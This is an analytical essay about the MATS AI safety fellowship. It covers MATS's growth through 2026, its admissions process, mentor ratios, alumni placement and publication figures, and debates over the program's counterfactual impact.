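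In his interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd discussed why applicants in practice need some tangible research output to get in. One applicant in the thread, who was new to AI and had no PhD or coding skills, had looked for a stream that would let them think, write and be challenged until they arrived at a thesis, but most mentors seemed to want someone to test a specific hypothesis.

Competition for the extension might add to the pressure. When a commenter suggested that this was why scholars skipped strategy workshops, Kidd replied that MATS had accepted 75% of all scholars into the last extension. Another commenter asked what percentage had applied, but nobody answered in the thread. If MATS accepted its usual share of roughly 80% of applicants, about 94 of the 98 scholars applied.

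A walk around a poster session is weak evidence about depth, and the winter 2026 posters varied widely. Of the 54 posters, 17 were on interpretability, 13 on oversight and control, eight on governance and strategy, six each on evaluations and agency, and four on security. One team entered an autonomous AI agent in more than 30 hacking competitions, where it beat most human teams, a result anyone can judge at a glance. One of the agency projects derived lower bounds on what a system must know about the world to guarantee safety, which sounds much closer to what the mentor wanted, but only about a ninth of the posters were on agency.

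Jeremy, another critic, blamed MATS's choice of mentors. He wrote that it had "kicked out" nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of technical alignment and replaced them with people working on easy ones. Kidd explained that this referred to two mentors, one of whom had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research scholar. The decision drew on the selection committee, which included experts in their field, and on feedback from past scholars. Jeremy confirmed that he meant those two and called MATS the best-run organization he had encountered. He still thought it was too easy for Kidd to defer to a committee when, in Jeremy's view, most of the field had its priorities wrong.

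The makeup of that committee gives this objection some force. On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd said MATS had built it from the experts Coefficient Giving would consult about grants. The host, Jacob Haimes, called this a red or perhaps orange flag. Kidd denied that MATS chose mentors to suit its funding, and said it hadn't consulted Coefficient Giving about them for at least two and a half years. But outside advisors give MATS less independence from its funder if the funder already trusts them. In the thread, Kidd answered such worries partly by saying that MATS deliberately puts people who disagree with one another on the committee.

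### The worry about growing too fast

Kidd had defended MATS against a related charge in 2023. Critics of "mass movement building" feared that programs like MATS would dilute the quality of safety research or train people who then went to work on making AI more capable. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd replied in part that far fewer people work on safety than on capabilities, so each extra safety researcher should make more difference.

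Suppose there are 20,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a program adds 100 people to each group. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers falls from 20 to 1 to about 18 to 1. Someone who thinks the main danger is that powerful AI will arrive too soon won't be reassured by the lower ratio, because the program has also added 100 capabilities researchers. MATS's split would be far more favorable than the one in this example, since Kidd estimated that only about 2% of alumni worked on capabilities at frontier labs.

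In his 2025 post, Kidd wrote that he didn't really understand the worry about dilution. He trusted programs to keep their standards high, and he pointed out that AI companies had kept growing two- or threefold a year without dilution holding them back. Habryka replied that this growth had been bad for the world. He also thought filtering people out was much harder than Kidd supposed, because some of those rejected come to resent the field and try to get in by gaming its standards, which makes everyone's judgments less reliable. Kidd said he hadn't felt much pressure of that kind from rejected applicants, but wondered if it might come with time.

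Another commenter thought the rate of growth mattered more than the final size. If newcomers arrive slowly, they have time to absorb what the field has learned and pass it on, but above some rate they don't. Strict selection at MATS wouldn't fully solve the problem, because people develop in local groups before they apply, and those groups could already be full of weaker peers. Selection also takes skilled people's time, and good candidates are easier to miss among many applications.

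Kidd wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger in eight years, which would take growth of 33% to 78% a year. He estimated that the number of working safety researchers was growing by 25% a year, which would make the field only about six times larger over the same period. By his count, applications to MATS were growing by 80% a year, so the crowding is probably worse among people trying to enter the field than among those already working in it. A commenter who does similar work agreed with Kidd, noting that banks and consulting firms choose well from huge numbers of ambitious applicants, but added that a bank soon finds out whether it has hired the wrong people, while people in AI safety often don't.

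### Data that would help to settle the argument

Habryka asked whether MATS had plots of each mentor's ratings over time. These would be the most useful thing to publish, because an average over all mentors can change when the mentors do. In a hypothetical example, four mentors give their scholars an average rating of 7.5 in one cohort and 7.2 two years later. In the later cohort, four new mentors, who have the same number of scholars and care mostly about coding, give an average of 8.0. The overall average rises from 7.5 to 7.6, although all four original mentors may think the scholars have got worse.

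MATS already has ratings for at least four cohorts and could compare only those from mentors who took part in several. It could also publish separate averages for mission alignment and knowledge of AI safety, even though the two scores tend to move together. The comparison would be imperfect because mentors may become stricter with experience, and a well-known mentor can choose from better applicants each year.

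MATS could test Habryka's claim that half the scholars can't explain the risk from AI. Lermen suggested asking applicants basic questions without internet access, such as why a system trained by trial and error might come to seek power. MATS could give every cohort the same questions at the start and end of the program, and have the answers graded by people who don't know which cohort wrote them.

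The depth of research is harder to measure. Publication counts don't help, because they favor the quick, visible results that the mentor complained about. Research-plan grades aren't a good substitute either, since *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* found that they barely correlated with mentors' ratings or with later publications. MATS could ask outside researchers to read projects from several cohorts with the names and dates removed, ideally at least two years after each cohort finished. Kidd suggested a long-term comparison with other programs, including SPAR, a remote part-time program that had accepted about 300 people in its latest round. He was willing to bet that the average SPAR participant had less impact than the average MATS scholar. Habryka readily agreed, since he had never claimed that MATS would do better by admitting everyone.

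## Summer and autumn 2026: 120 places, 100 mentors and a third cohort a year

MATS announced that its summer 2026 cohort (MATS 10.0) would be its largest so far, with 120 scholars and 100 mentors. The previous winter cohort had 87 scholars and just over 50 mentors.

MATS hasn't published the number of scholars who took part in the summer, but the running total on its home page allows an estimate. The page, *Launch your career in AI alignment & security*, listed over 527 scholars at some point after autumn applications closed in June, and 631 by September. The autumn scholars hadn't arrived yet, so the difference of 104 is most likely the summer cohort. The lower figure seems to include everyone through the winter cohort, because MATS had counted 446 scholars before that cohort started, and adding the winter cohort's 87 gives 533.

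The number of extensions suggests a similar cohort size. In July, MATS expected about 80 people to stay on after the summer. If they were the usual three-quarters of the cohort, there were about 107 scholars in total. The cohort therefore probably had a little over 100, which would still be a record, but only slightly more than the 98 of summer 2025.

### A third cohort

In autumn 2026, MATS ran a third cohort in a single year for the first time. MATS 11.0 lasted ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, in Berkeley and London. MATS described the cohort as part of a permanent shift to three fellowships a year.

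The size of the autumn cohort is harder to estimate. MATS's *Program Talent Manager* (2026), a job advertisement from February, mentions plans for at least 100 scholars and 50 mentors in each cohort, but also a total of "250+" scholars a year. Three cohorts of 100 would make 300. With 87 scholars in the winter and 120 planned for the summer, a total of 250 would leave only 43 for the autumn. Since 250 was a minimum, the autumn cohort could have been larger than that, but it was probably still the smallest of the three.

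The winter 2027 cohort runs from January 19 to April 10, and MATS has set the summer 2027 program for June 1 to August 20. It hasn't announced dates for an autumn 2027 cohort.

The main phases of the three 2026 cohorts add up to 34 weeks, up from 20 weeks for the two cohorts in 2024. This leaves little time between cohorts, so MATS has to select scholars for one cohort while another is running. Applications for winter 2027 closed three weeks before the autumn scholars started, and mentors reviewed them in October and early November.

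### Biosecurity and new organizations

Applicants for summer 2026 could choose from five tracks: empirical research, theory, policy and strategy, technical governance, and computing infrastructure. In the autumn, MATS rearranged these and added biosecurity and "founding and field-building", bringing the number to seven.

MATS says it has a biosecurity track because AI models trained on biological data, chatbots that can help with laboratory work, and AI design tools may make dangerous pathogens easier to produce before existing defenses can cope. It wants technical projects that could realistically make a difference within 6 to 12 months. One stream studies protective equipment and shelters that people could improvise during a pandemic. Another measures how much AI helps novices in a real laboratory, using their chat logs and weekly notebook entries.

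Some of this research could be dangerous to publish, so mentors and scholars have to agree early about what they can disclose. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which is working on software that screens orders for synthetic DNA, requires its scholars to sign a confidentiality agreement and let it review their work before publication.

Scholars in the founding track start an organization or program instead of doing a conventional research project. According to MATS's *Founding and Field-Building*, AI safety has more promising ideas than capable managers to carry them out, and money is becoming available faster than organizations can use it. Kidd had made much the same argument in his post about founders. In the stream run by the course provider BlueDot Impact, scholars spend the first week or two deciding what to build and the rest of the program building it.

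In 2024, Nanda was skeptical of inexperienced people founding organizations. MATS partly avoids this problem by using founders and chief executives as mentors, and some mentors also want experienced applicants. The criteria for one stream are a strong record of running AI safety programs or an impressive career elsewhere, such as five years at a top consultancy with faster promotion than usual. Other mentors are open to a much wider range of people. The first scholars in this track finished on December 4, so it is too early to know whether their organizations will last.

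One of the track's mentors for winter 2027 is Oliver Habryka, who argued a year earlier that the median MATS participant was getting worse.

### The residency

Kidd's appeal for 2026 had also proposed a residency of one to two years for senior researchers. MATS opened applications for a revised version on August 25, 2026. MATS will take up to 30 residents a year, for 6 to 24 months each, and the first will start in early 2027.

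Unlike the main program, the residency is for people who already have a substantial body of work. Residents are employees with health insurance, a pension and a salary of $155,000 to $285,000. They have no fixed limit on computing power and can work in Berkeley, London or Washington. Salaries for thirty residents would cost MATS between $4.65 million and $8.55 million a year.

MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes three kinds of residency:

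- Bridge is for experienced people moving into AI safety from other fields, such as professors on sabbatical or cybersecurity specialists. It lasts 6 to 24 months and includes help with finding a job afterward.
- Anchor is the closest to Kidd's original idea. It gives independent safety researchers one to two years as staff researchers, with a review after 12 months.
- Incubation is for people starting a new research agenda, and possibly an organization to pursue it. Applicants need a 90-day plan that states when they would stop or change direction.

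Bridge is also open to former MATS scholars who temporarily can't join a frontier lab. For them, it could be a more secure alternative to independent research.

### How streams differ

MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists 62 streams for winter 2027, many in more than one track. The empirical track has 37, policy and governance 12, biosecurity nine, founding and strategy seven each, theory six, and systems security four. Counting each stream once, 16 of the 62 (26%) are in policy, governance or strategy. In winter 2024–25, governance and strategy had 16% of the mentors. The comparison is rough because a stream can have several mentors, but the area's share has probably grown since the argument over careers in 2024.

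A stream can be led by one researcher, a whole organization or a group of mentors from several organizations, and this affects what a scholar's time at MATS is like.

Neel Nanda chooses his own scholars and sets the direction of their research. He has worked with about 60 so far, almost as many as were in the winter 2023–24 cohort. He starts by asking what stands in the way of making highly capable AI safe, then picks the parts of the problem that researchers can study in today's models. Scholars might examine a model's internal workings, or just read its written reasoning and edit that text to see how the answer changes. Arthur Conmy, who runs a separate interpretability stream, also interviews some of the people who take part in Nanda's trial but aren't selected.

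The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works more like an employer. It wants people with a strong mathematical background to help explain precisely how neural networks produce their behavior. ARC matches each scholar with a mentor, and the two choose a project that fits ARC's goals and the scholar's interests. Most scholars work on several projects, and some have more than one mentor. Scholars typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

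In the summer 2026 megastream, scholars chose a project after the pitch session. Each project's main mentor made the important decisions, while co-mentors joined meetings and gave feedback. Some co-mentors were as involved as the main mentor. Projects ranged from AI control to the welfare of AI models.

By autumn, the megastream had become the Anthropic stream. Its description was nearly the same, including the pitch session and trial week, but no longer mentioned pitches from researchers at OpenAI, Redwood Research and elsewhere. MATS also dropped the option of naming preferred mentors in the application. OpenAI's safety team had its own stream that autumn, and Redwood has one for winter 2027, so applicants who want to work with researchers at several of these organizations have to apply to more streams.

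### Scholars per mentor

The table brings together every cohort since winter 2023–24.

| Cohort | Main phase | Scholars | Mentors | Scholars per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 (5.0) | 10 weeks | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Summer 2024 (6.0) | 10 weeks | About 90 | About 40 | About 2.3 |
| Winter 2024–25 (7.0) | 10 weeks | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 (8.0) | 10 weeks | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Winter 2026 (9.0) | 12 weeks | 87 | Over 50 | 1.7 or less |
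| Summer 2026 (10.0), as announced | 12 weeks | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |
| Autumn 2026 (11.0) | 10 weeks | No figure | No figure | Unknown |

If only about 104 scholars and all 100 mentors took part in summer 2026, the latest known ratio would be close to 1.0 scholars per mentor. The first ratio would be 2.7 if we count the 23 mentors that Rocket and colleagues name. Either way, the number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of scholars.

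The change in the ratio since 2023–24 doesn't necessarily mean that scholars get nearly three times as much attention, because mentors increasingly share scholars. If two mentors supervise the same two scholars, the ratio is 1.0, but each scholar may still have only one meeting a week. MATS also doesn't explain whom it counts as a mentor. Dozens of researchers pitched projects to the summer 2026 megastream, and if MATS counted many of them, they could account for much of the increase from just over 50 mentors to 100.

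The time mentors promise also varies a lot. In a summer stream on agent foundations, the default was an hour alone with the mentor and a two-hour group meeting each week. Halcyon, which backs new safety organizations, offers three co-mentors in the founding track but schedules only one 45-minute meeting every two weeks, about an eighth as much time, with more if needed.

Averages also hide large streams. If one mentor takes ten scholars and nine others take one each, the ratio is 1.9 scholars per mentor, yet more than half of the scholars share their mentor with nine other people. Nanda's ten scholars in winter 2023–24 were in that position. To show how much attention scholars receive, MATS would need to publish the hours they spend with mentors each week.

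### The central review

MATS received 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, 71% more than for the winter. The first form took only an hour or two, which may have encouraged people to apply. The doctoral share of applicants appears to have fallen from 28% to 8%, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, but the education figures for that summer add up to only 75%, so some data is probably missing.

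In winter 2026, MATS moved part of the review away from individual streams. That summer it went much further, narrowing the applicant pool before mentors reviewed any applications.

The detailed figures come from the same unsigned analysis of MATS's admissions data as the earlier applicant counts, which is hosted outside MATS's own website. After removing seven duplicates, *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these totals:

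| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90% |
| Reached review by streams | 804 | 36% |
| Invited to a work test or interview, or ranked | 519 | 24% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 9% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 6% |

The other 63 people whom streams ranked went on a waiting list.

The analysis is inconsistent about the number who reached the streams. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* puts it at about 600. That figure most likely refers to the empirical track, where 638 people got that far. But according to the page with the table, about 30% of those who reached the streams were ranked, which fits a total of 600 better than 804.

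Language models did much of the early sorting. One removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, and others graded the remaining applications against written criteria. In the empirical track, research skills counted for 50% of the score, technical execution for 35% and soft skills for 15%. MATS multiplied the research score by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, 0.85 if it was in an adjacent area and 0.6 if it was in a more distant one.

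An applicant who scored 80 out of 100 for research skills, 70 for technical execution and 60 for soft skills would get a total of 73.5 with directly relevant experience, 67.5 with experience in an adjacent area and 57.5 with more distant experience. MATS says it wants people whom other routes overlook, including technical researchers who have never worked on machine learning, but this formula put many of them at a disadvantage.

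The score agreed fairly well with the streams' own choices. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) reports that, across the whole pool, an applicant ranked by a stream scored higher than an unranked one 82% of the time. Some of this agreement was automatic, because applicants with low scores rarely reached the streams to be ranked. Among all applicants who reached the streams, the figure was 68%.

This doesn't show that the score identifies good researchers. The analysis dates from May 10, 2026, before the scholars had started, so it includes no mentor ratings for them. Among applicants who took a take-home test for the megastream, the score was almost unrelated to test results, though these applicants had such similar scores that a relationship would have been hard to detect.

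### Applying for the later cohorts

For winter 2027, MATS kept the central review but expanded the first form to include two long answers, a 20-minute reasoning test and, in some tracks, extra questions. Applicants who passed then chose their streams, but those in the empirical track first had to take one or two tests of research judgment and technical skill. The coding test took three to five hours.

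Mentors then reviewed the applications and ranked the applicants they wanted, often after an interview or another test. Applicants also ranked the streams, and MATS used both sets of rankings to decide who got an offer.

One successful applicant described the autumn 2026 process in *My MATS 11.0 application experience*. The applicant had just completed a degree in mathematics and computer science, and had research experience but no machine learning on their résumé. They had about a week to take two tests and write their stream applications. They applied to nine streams, answered 14 questions and wrote about 4,500 words, which took 20 to 25 hours.

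The applicant scored 435 out of 600 on the coding test, apparently near the bottom of the range. Eight streams turned them down. OpenAI's safety team invited them to a 25-minute interview, gave them a paper the day before to present, and accepted them within a few days. The applicant thought they got the interview mainly because of their essay.

The whole process took 35 to 40 hours. In hindsight, they would have applied to only three to five streams, preferably ones with several mentors, because a single application can reach every mentor in a stream.

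## Where alumni work

The most detailed public account of scholars' later careers is the alumni impact analysis MATS published in autumn 2024. MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, who took part before most of the program's growth, in early and mid-2024. Seventy-two people replied, or 46% of those alumni. The last of these cohorts finished its main phase in summer 2023, so everyone had at least a few months to find work before the survey.

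Among the respondents, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. MATS reports the total, 78%, as its headline figure. The other respondents included a postdoc in an unrelated field who still thought about alignment in their spare time.

The 78% who had stayed in the field include independent researchers living on grants as well as people who had found jobs in it. One respondent had been applying for safety jobs for years and now found short-term grants too stressful.

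MATS first reported that 7% of respondents worked on AI capabilities, but later corrected this to 1.4%, or one person. Of the five people on the original list, two hadn't completed the program before winter 2023–24, and another two had answered only in September 2024, too late for the statistics. MATS calculates that adding those two late answers would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but argues that this would be misleading because several other alumni had also answered late.

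Two of the three remaining alumni worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a language model acquires most of its abilities, and one of them also worked on alignment. The third was at a startup incubator and described the work as boosting AI safety, which most people wouldn't count as capabilities work.

### What the missing answers could change

If 72 people were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 in total, and about 85 didn't reply. Around 56 of the respondents were doing alignment work. The true share for all 157 depends on what the other 85 were doing:

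| Non-respondents doing alignment work | Share of all alumni |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| 39%, half the respondents' rate | 57% |
| 78%, the same as respondents | 78% |
| All | 90% |

Neither extreme is plausible. People who have left AI safety have less reason to fill in a long survey about it, so the true share was probably below 78%. But some people with demanding safety jobs probably ignored the survey, and nothing MATS published shows which group was larger. The possible range for jobs and internships, excluding independent research, is 22% to 76%.

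### Jobs, publications and complaints

Of the respondents, 54% had applied for a job since MATS and got past the first round of interviews. Among those who gave details, 64% (at most 25 people) had accepted an offer. Only 8% said MATS hadn't helped them get through the hiring process. About half said it had improved their research or technical skills, and 38% said it had given them credentials that employers could easily recognize.

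Since starting MATS, 68% of respondents had published alignment research, most commonly as a LessWrong post, which doesn't require peer review. MATS reports that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without the program (this figure is separate from the 78% about careers). The result is hard to interpret because someone who saw only a small chance that MATS had made the difference could answer "possibly". Far fewer reported a large, specific benefit. Ten percent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, 14% said by one to six months, and 8% said it had made the work much better.

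Sixty-three percent of the alumni surveyed had found a research collaborator through MATS, and 15% had made none of the kinds of connection MATS asked about. Forty-six percent would have liked introductions to more collaborators, and 39% would have liked job recommendations.

MATS also asked whether the program had done any harm. It doesn't say how many people thought it had, but it published seven critical answers. Most were about what the scholar could have been doing instead. Two people thought they might have become better programmers or engineers without MATS, and another said writing a research proposal and preparing a talk had taken a lot of time away from research. One had strained their relationship with a PhD supervisor by leaving to work on something unrelated.

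Two answers are more worrying. One person probably wouldn't have gone into technical research without MATS, and wasn't sure the change was for the better. Another called the whole experience slightly negative. It had made them feel they had no place in the field and had slowed their involvement, although they didn't blame only MATS. People with experiences like this are probably underrepresented in a voluntary survey.

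### From 80% to 75%

MATS has since given placement figures in its advertisements and on its website:

| Date | Group | Share in AI safety | Share who co-founded an organization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 72 respondents from the first four cohorts | 78% | No figure |
| Autumn 2025 | Alumni who finished before 2025 | 80% | 10% |
| Around January 2026 | Alumni, with no cut-off date | About 80% | About 10% |
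| December 2026 | Alumni from before 2026 | 75% | No figure |

The last three figures were given without an explanation of how they were calculated. In a comment on the 2024 analysis, MATS said it was looking up where each former scholar worked, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. If the later figures come from that work, non-response affects them much less, but MATS hasn't said whether they do. It also hasn't said whether PhD students and independent researchers count, or how it handles people it can't trace.

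The share of alumni working in the field could have fallen from 80% to 75% even if none of the older alumni had left, because the second figure covers many more people. MATS had counted 446 scholars by the end of 2025. The two cohorts that finished their main phases that year had 77 and 98 scholars, which leaves about 271 from earlier years. If 80% of those 271, or 217 people, were still in the field in December 2026, another 118 would be needed to reach 75% of all 446, or about 335 people. Those 118 would be 67% of the 175 scholars from 2025.

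Newer alumni may have a lower rate because they have had less time to find work. Scholars from summer 2025 who took a twelve-month extension finished it only around autumn 2026. But the rate could also have fallen because older alumni left AI safety, or because newer scholars are having more trouble finding jobs than earlier ones did. MATS could distinguish these explanations by publishing each cohort's rate at the same point, such as a year after its scholars finished.

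The figure from around January 2026 is the hardest to interpret. MATS wrote that about 80% of alumni "now work directly in AI safety/security" and no longer limited the figure to people who had finished before 2025. But 75 of the 98 summer scholars had gone on to the extension a few months earlier. MATS either counted these scholars, whom it was still paying, as working in the field or left them out without saying so.

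### Which employers

In autumn 2025, MATS said that more than 200 of its pre-2025 alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND, Redwood Research, METR, Apollo Research and other organizations. These organizations include companies, a government body and nonprofits, and MATS doesn't say how many alumni worked at each.

MATS had about 271 pre-2025 alumni by its running count, or about 314 if we add up the cohorts, perhaps because some people took part more than once. Eighty percent of these would be 217 to 251 people. If more than 200 of them had positions at organizations, no more than about 50 were working on their own, or at most 16% of all alumni. In the 2024 survey, 29% of respondents were independent. The methods differ too much for a precise comparison, but many alumni seem to have moved from grants into jobs.

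*Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of a 2025 survey, divides 106 respondents by cohort and gives the share of each cohort at an "AI safety org" and a "frontier lab". Across all cohorts, the shares come to about 95% at safety organizations and 81% at frontier labs, so at least three-quarters of respondents would have to be at both. All 18 people from extension 8.1 are listed under frontier labs, although their extension was only just beginning. The columns must measure something other than a person's employer, or contain a mistake. The text gives a more believable range of 50% to 80% or more at safety nonprofits and companies. The analysis has no percentages for government or academia.

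Its publication figures are more plausible. About 64% of the 106 had published something since MATS, and a third had a paper at a top conference. Nearly half of those whose last cohort was in 2024 or earlier had a top conference paper, compared with about a quarter of later alumni, who had had less time to publish. *MATS fellow selection*, which summarizes the whole analysis, recommends treating the alumni survey as an upper bound because successful people were more likely to respond.

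The 1.4% figure for alumni working on capabilities is also uncertain. Kidd has estimated that about 2% of alumni did such work at frontier labs. But a commenter writing on behalf of MATS under Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026) said that MATS's career data showed eight alumni in safety roles for every one in capabilities. If 75% to 80% of alumni work in safety, that ratio implies that 9% to 10% work in capabilities, or around 40 of the 446. The commenter may have been counting jobs at any technology company, whereas Kidd counted only frontier labs. Still, 9% to 10% is several times the figure that MATS's defenders usually cite, and one of them cited the 1.4% in the same discussion.

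### A dataset from outside MATS

The best independent check comes from Chris Clay, who collected more than 600 profiles of people from nine AI safety and governance fellowships. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Laura Thomas-Walters, 2026) calls this the largest dataset of alumni in the field. Of all the profiles, 218 (about a third) were from MATS, and some of the people in the dataset were still in a fellowship.

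Clay used AI tools to extract the data, then judged himself whether each person worked in AI safety. He had no formal definition, said he had been "eyeballing it a bit", and described the results as a rough guide. His estimate of the share working in AI safety was very similar to MATS's own. This is some reassurance that MATS didn't make up its figure, but a generous idea of what counts as safety work would raise both estimates.

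Clay also estimated that 4.5% of the fellows, about 30 people, worked at frontier labs but not on safety teams. The estimate covers all nine programs, several of which train people for policy or journalism, so the rate for MATS alone could well be higher.

According to the profiles, 15% of MATS participants had done another fellowship beforehand and 7% did one afterward. For ERA, the figures were 10% before and 20% after. MATS therefore seems to come relatively late in people's training, and some of its scholars were well on their way into the field when they arrived.

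### Papers and citations

| Date | Papers | Citations | h-index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 115+ | 5,200+ | 32 |
| Around January 2026 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 37 |
| December 2026 | 215+ | 17,000+ | 59 |

An h-index of 59 means that 59 of the papers have at least 59 citations each. In a little over a year, the number of papers nearly doubled and citations more than tripled.

Some of this growth would have happened even if the program had stopped. Papers keep gaining citations for years, and an h-index can't go down unless somebody corrects the data. AI research as a whole has also expanded, so there are more new papers to cite the old ones. The number of papers is a better measure of current output, though it probably reflects work that scholars began a year or more earlier.

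MATS doesn't explain how it attributes a paper to the program. Its advertisements mention papers that scholars "co-authored", so a paper with one scholar and nine other researchers may count in full. MATS has also changed its wording from preprints to "research publications", which could include more kinds of work. Like the placement figures, these totals don't show what the same people would have done without MATS.

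### How much did MATS cause?

MATS admits 7% of its applicants, so its alumni should be successful even if the program teaches them nothing. Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety, looked at 17 training programs in the field and found that none had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who hadn't taken part. MATS was among the most open of the programs. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their results.

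Thomas-Walters thought the most telling result in the 2024 survey was that 30% of alumni would have come to MATS without a stipend. People that committed might well have gone into alignment research without the program. If so, MATS could be measuring how well it selects people and presenting this as the program's effect. This is consistent with the answers Rocket and colleagues collected in winter 2023–24, when many scholars expected that they would have done alignment research without MATS.

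Kidd describes the purpose of MATS as "acceleration", because training a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small number of mentors. He doesn't claim that the program converts people to AI safety. Without MATS, he thinks, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. He also argues that the strongest applicants would go elsewhere if they had a better offer, since a job at a leading safety organization pays more and has more prestige.

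This is a reasonable aim, but it means a placement rate overstates the benefit. If a scholar would have found the same job a year later, MATS has added one year of safety work rather than a whole career.

#### What the founders say

The strongest individual evidence comes from people who started organizations. Marius Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, and has said several times that it wouldn't exist without MATS. He told Bergal of Coefficient Giving that the program gave him time to experiment and develop a research agenda, and that he found his first colleagues there. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, said that something like his agenda would probably have appeared anyway, but that MATS brought it forward by more than a year.

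The founders' accounts are specific, and founders know things about their own organizations that no outsider could find out. But they are guessing about what would have happened without MATS. MATS chose which accounts to publish, and it naturally has none from people it rejected who went on to found something similar. Hobbhahn has also been a MATS mentor and has advised the program on choosing mentors.

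Hobbhahn's founding of Apollo also had several causes. He was already doing safety research on a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund before MATS, and he told Bergal that such grants had been "super important" to him. He also credited people in the Bay Area who encouraged him and the donors who provided Apollo's starting capital. All of these could have been necessary. If each funder took full credit for Apollo, their combined totals would count it three or four times.

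Other answers in the 2024 survey show how loosely people make these judgments. One person who had organized two conferences said that the conferences probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months.

Bergal has better data on a broader question. In 2023 her team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Only six (2%) named SERI MATS among their top four influences, while 82 named a university group and 66 named the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. She warns that the sample wasn't representative and that respondents knew the survey came from a funder of many of these programs. The survey also mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when few people had been through MATS. The result fits Kidd's description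 of the program, since someone who had already decided to work on AI safety may not list the fellowship that helped them do it sooner.

#### A comparison MATS could make

Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. Selection is imprecise, so the two groups should be similar, and later differences between them would mostly be due to the program. She proposes checking who is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. Much of this is visible on LinkedIn, but MATS would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

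Summer 2026 could provide a first test, because MATS made 126 offers and put another 63 people on a waiting list. If 75% of those with offers were working in the field 18 months later, compared with 60% of those on the waiting list, the 15-point gap would barely be statistically significant by the usual standard. Detecting a smaller effect would require data from several cohorts, or from several programs, as Thomas-Walters recommends.

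The comparison would be complicated by the lack of a single cutoff, since each stream ranked its own applicants and MATS may have admitted some people from the waiting list after others declined. Some of those who missed out will have joined another fellowship, so the comparison would show how much better MATS is than the next-best option, which is probably what a funder wants to know anyway. It could also test directly whether MATS helps people enter the field sooner, by measuring how long people in each group took to find their first safety job.

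However, comparing applicants just above and below the admission cutoff would miss any effect on the very best scholars. A MATS staff member wrote in the discussion of the summer 2023 retrospective that the top one to five scholars might account for most of a cohort's impact, a possibility MATS planned to investigate. If so, MATS could make little difference to the typical borderline applicant and still be worth its cost because it helped produce one organization like Apollo Research.

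One commenter went further than Thomas-Walters and proposed choosing at random among the best applicants for a single round. Kidd objected that artificial general intelligence might be only a few years away, and that giving the most important mentors slightly weaker scholars could do a lot of harm. This is a serious objection to a lottery, but it doesn't apply to looking up what past applicants are doing now. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had done several detailed, unpublished internal studies of MATS's impact, and that MATS was updating its own analysis.

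#### Who would have had the job instead?

Even a good comparison would not account for whom employers would have hired instead. If a safety organization fills its one vacancy with a MATS alumnus, and the runner-up would have done the job just as well, the field has gained nothing, even if the alumnus would have left AI safety without MATS.

How often this happens depends on what organizations are short of. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research programs in 2026. Żurek thinks the real shortages are of senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. On that view, MATS's 10% founding rate may be more important than its 75% placement rate, because a new organization can employ several junior researchers and adding one more to the field is worth less than the placement rate suggests. The founding figure from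 autumn 2025 covered only organizations that were still active, and MATS hasn't said how large they were.

### Does the work make AI safer?

A placement rate counts all jobs in AI safety equally, so someone could accept every figure above and still think that MATS does little good. MATS has confirmed that alumni on the safety teams of frontier labs generally count as working on alignment. The 2024 dispute about training people for labs centered on whether they should.

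Bergal believes that training programs have done much more good than harm, though she accepts that some may misrepresent ideas or give influence to the wrong people. Buck Shlegeris, a MATS mentor who runs Redwood Research, told her that MATS had helped produce a huge amount of research he was glad existed. He was unsure whether MATS's approach or Redwood's was the better way to increase such research, but thought MATS was at least competitive.

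Several commenters under her post disagreed. One argued that methods for making current AI systems behave well can help companies build more powerful systems without solving the problems those systems will pose. If so, a scholar could have a successful career in alignment and still make the situation worse, and a count of people in "capabilities" jobs would understate the harm. The commenter thought most research at MATS focused on making current systems behave well, but didn't think this was obviously a mistake.

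Another pointed out that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all owe something to earlier efforts to interest people in the risks of AI, and that if those efforts are blamed for the companies, they may have done more harm than good. Bergal replied that the efforts should then also get credit for the whole movement concerned with catastrophic risk, without which the world would probably face the same dangers with less preparation. Neither side can measure this, and MATS is too young to have helped found any of the three companies.

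Another commenter expected that perhaps half of the people who begin studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems' ability to do research. Someone else replied that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research. In a separate exchange about whether short timelines count against training programs, one person answered that newcomers often do useful work within a year. MATS may be slower for some, since a scholar who takes a twelve-month extension finishes about twenty months after applying, but the scholar spends most of that time on research.
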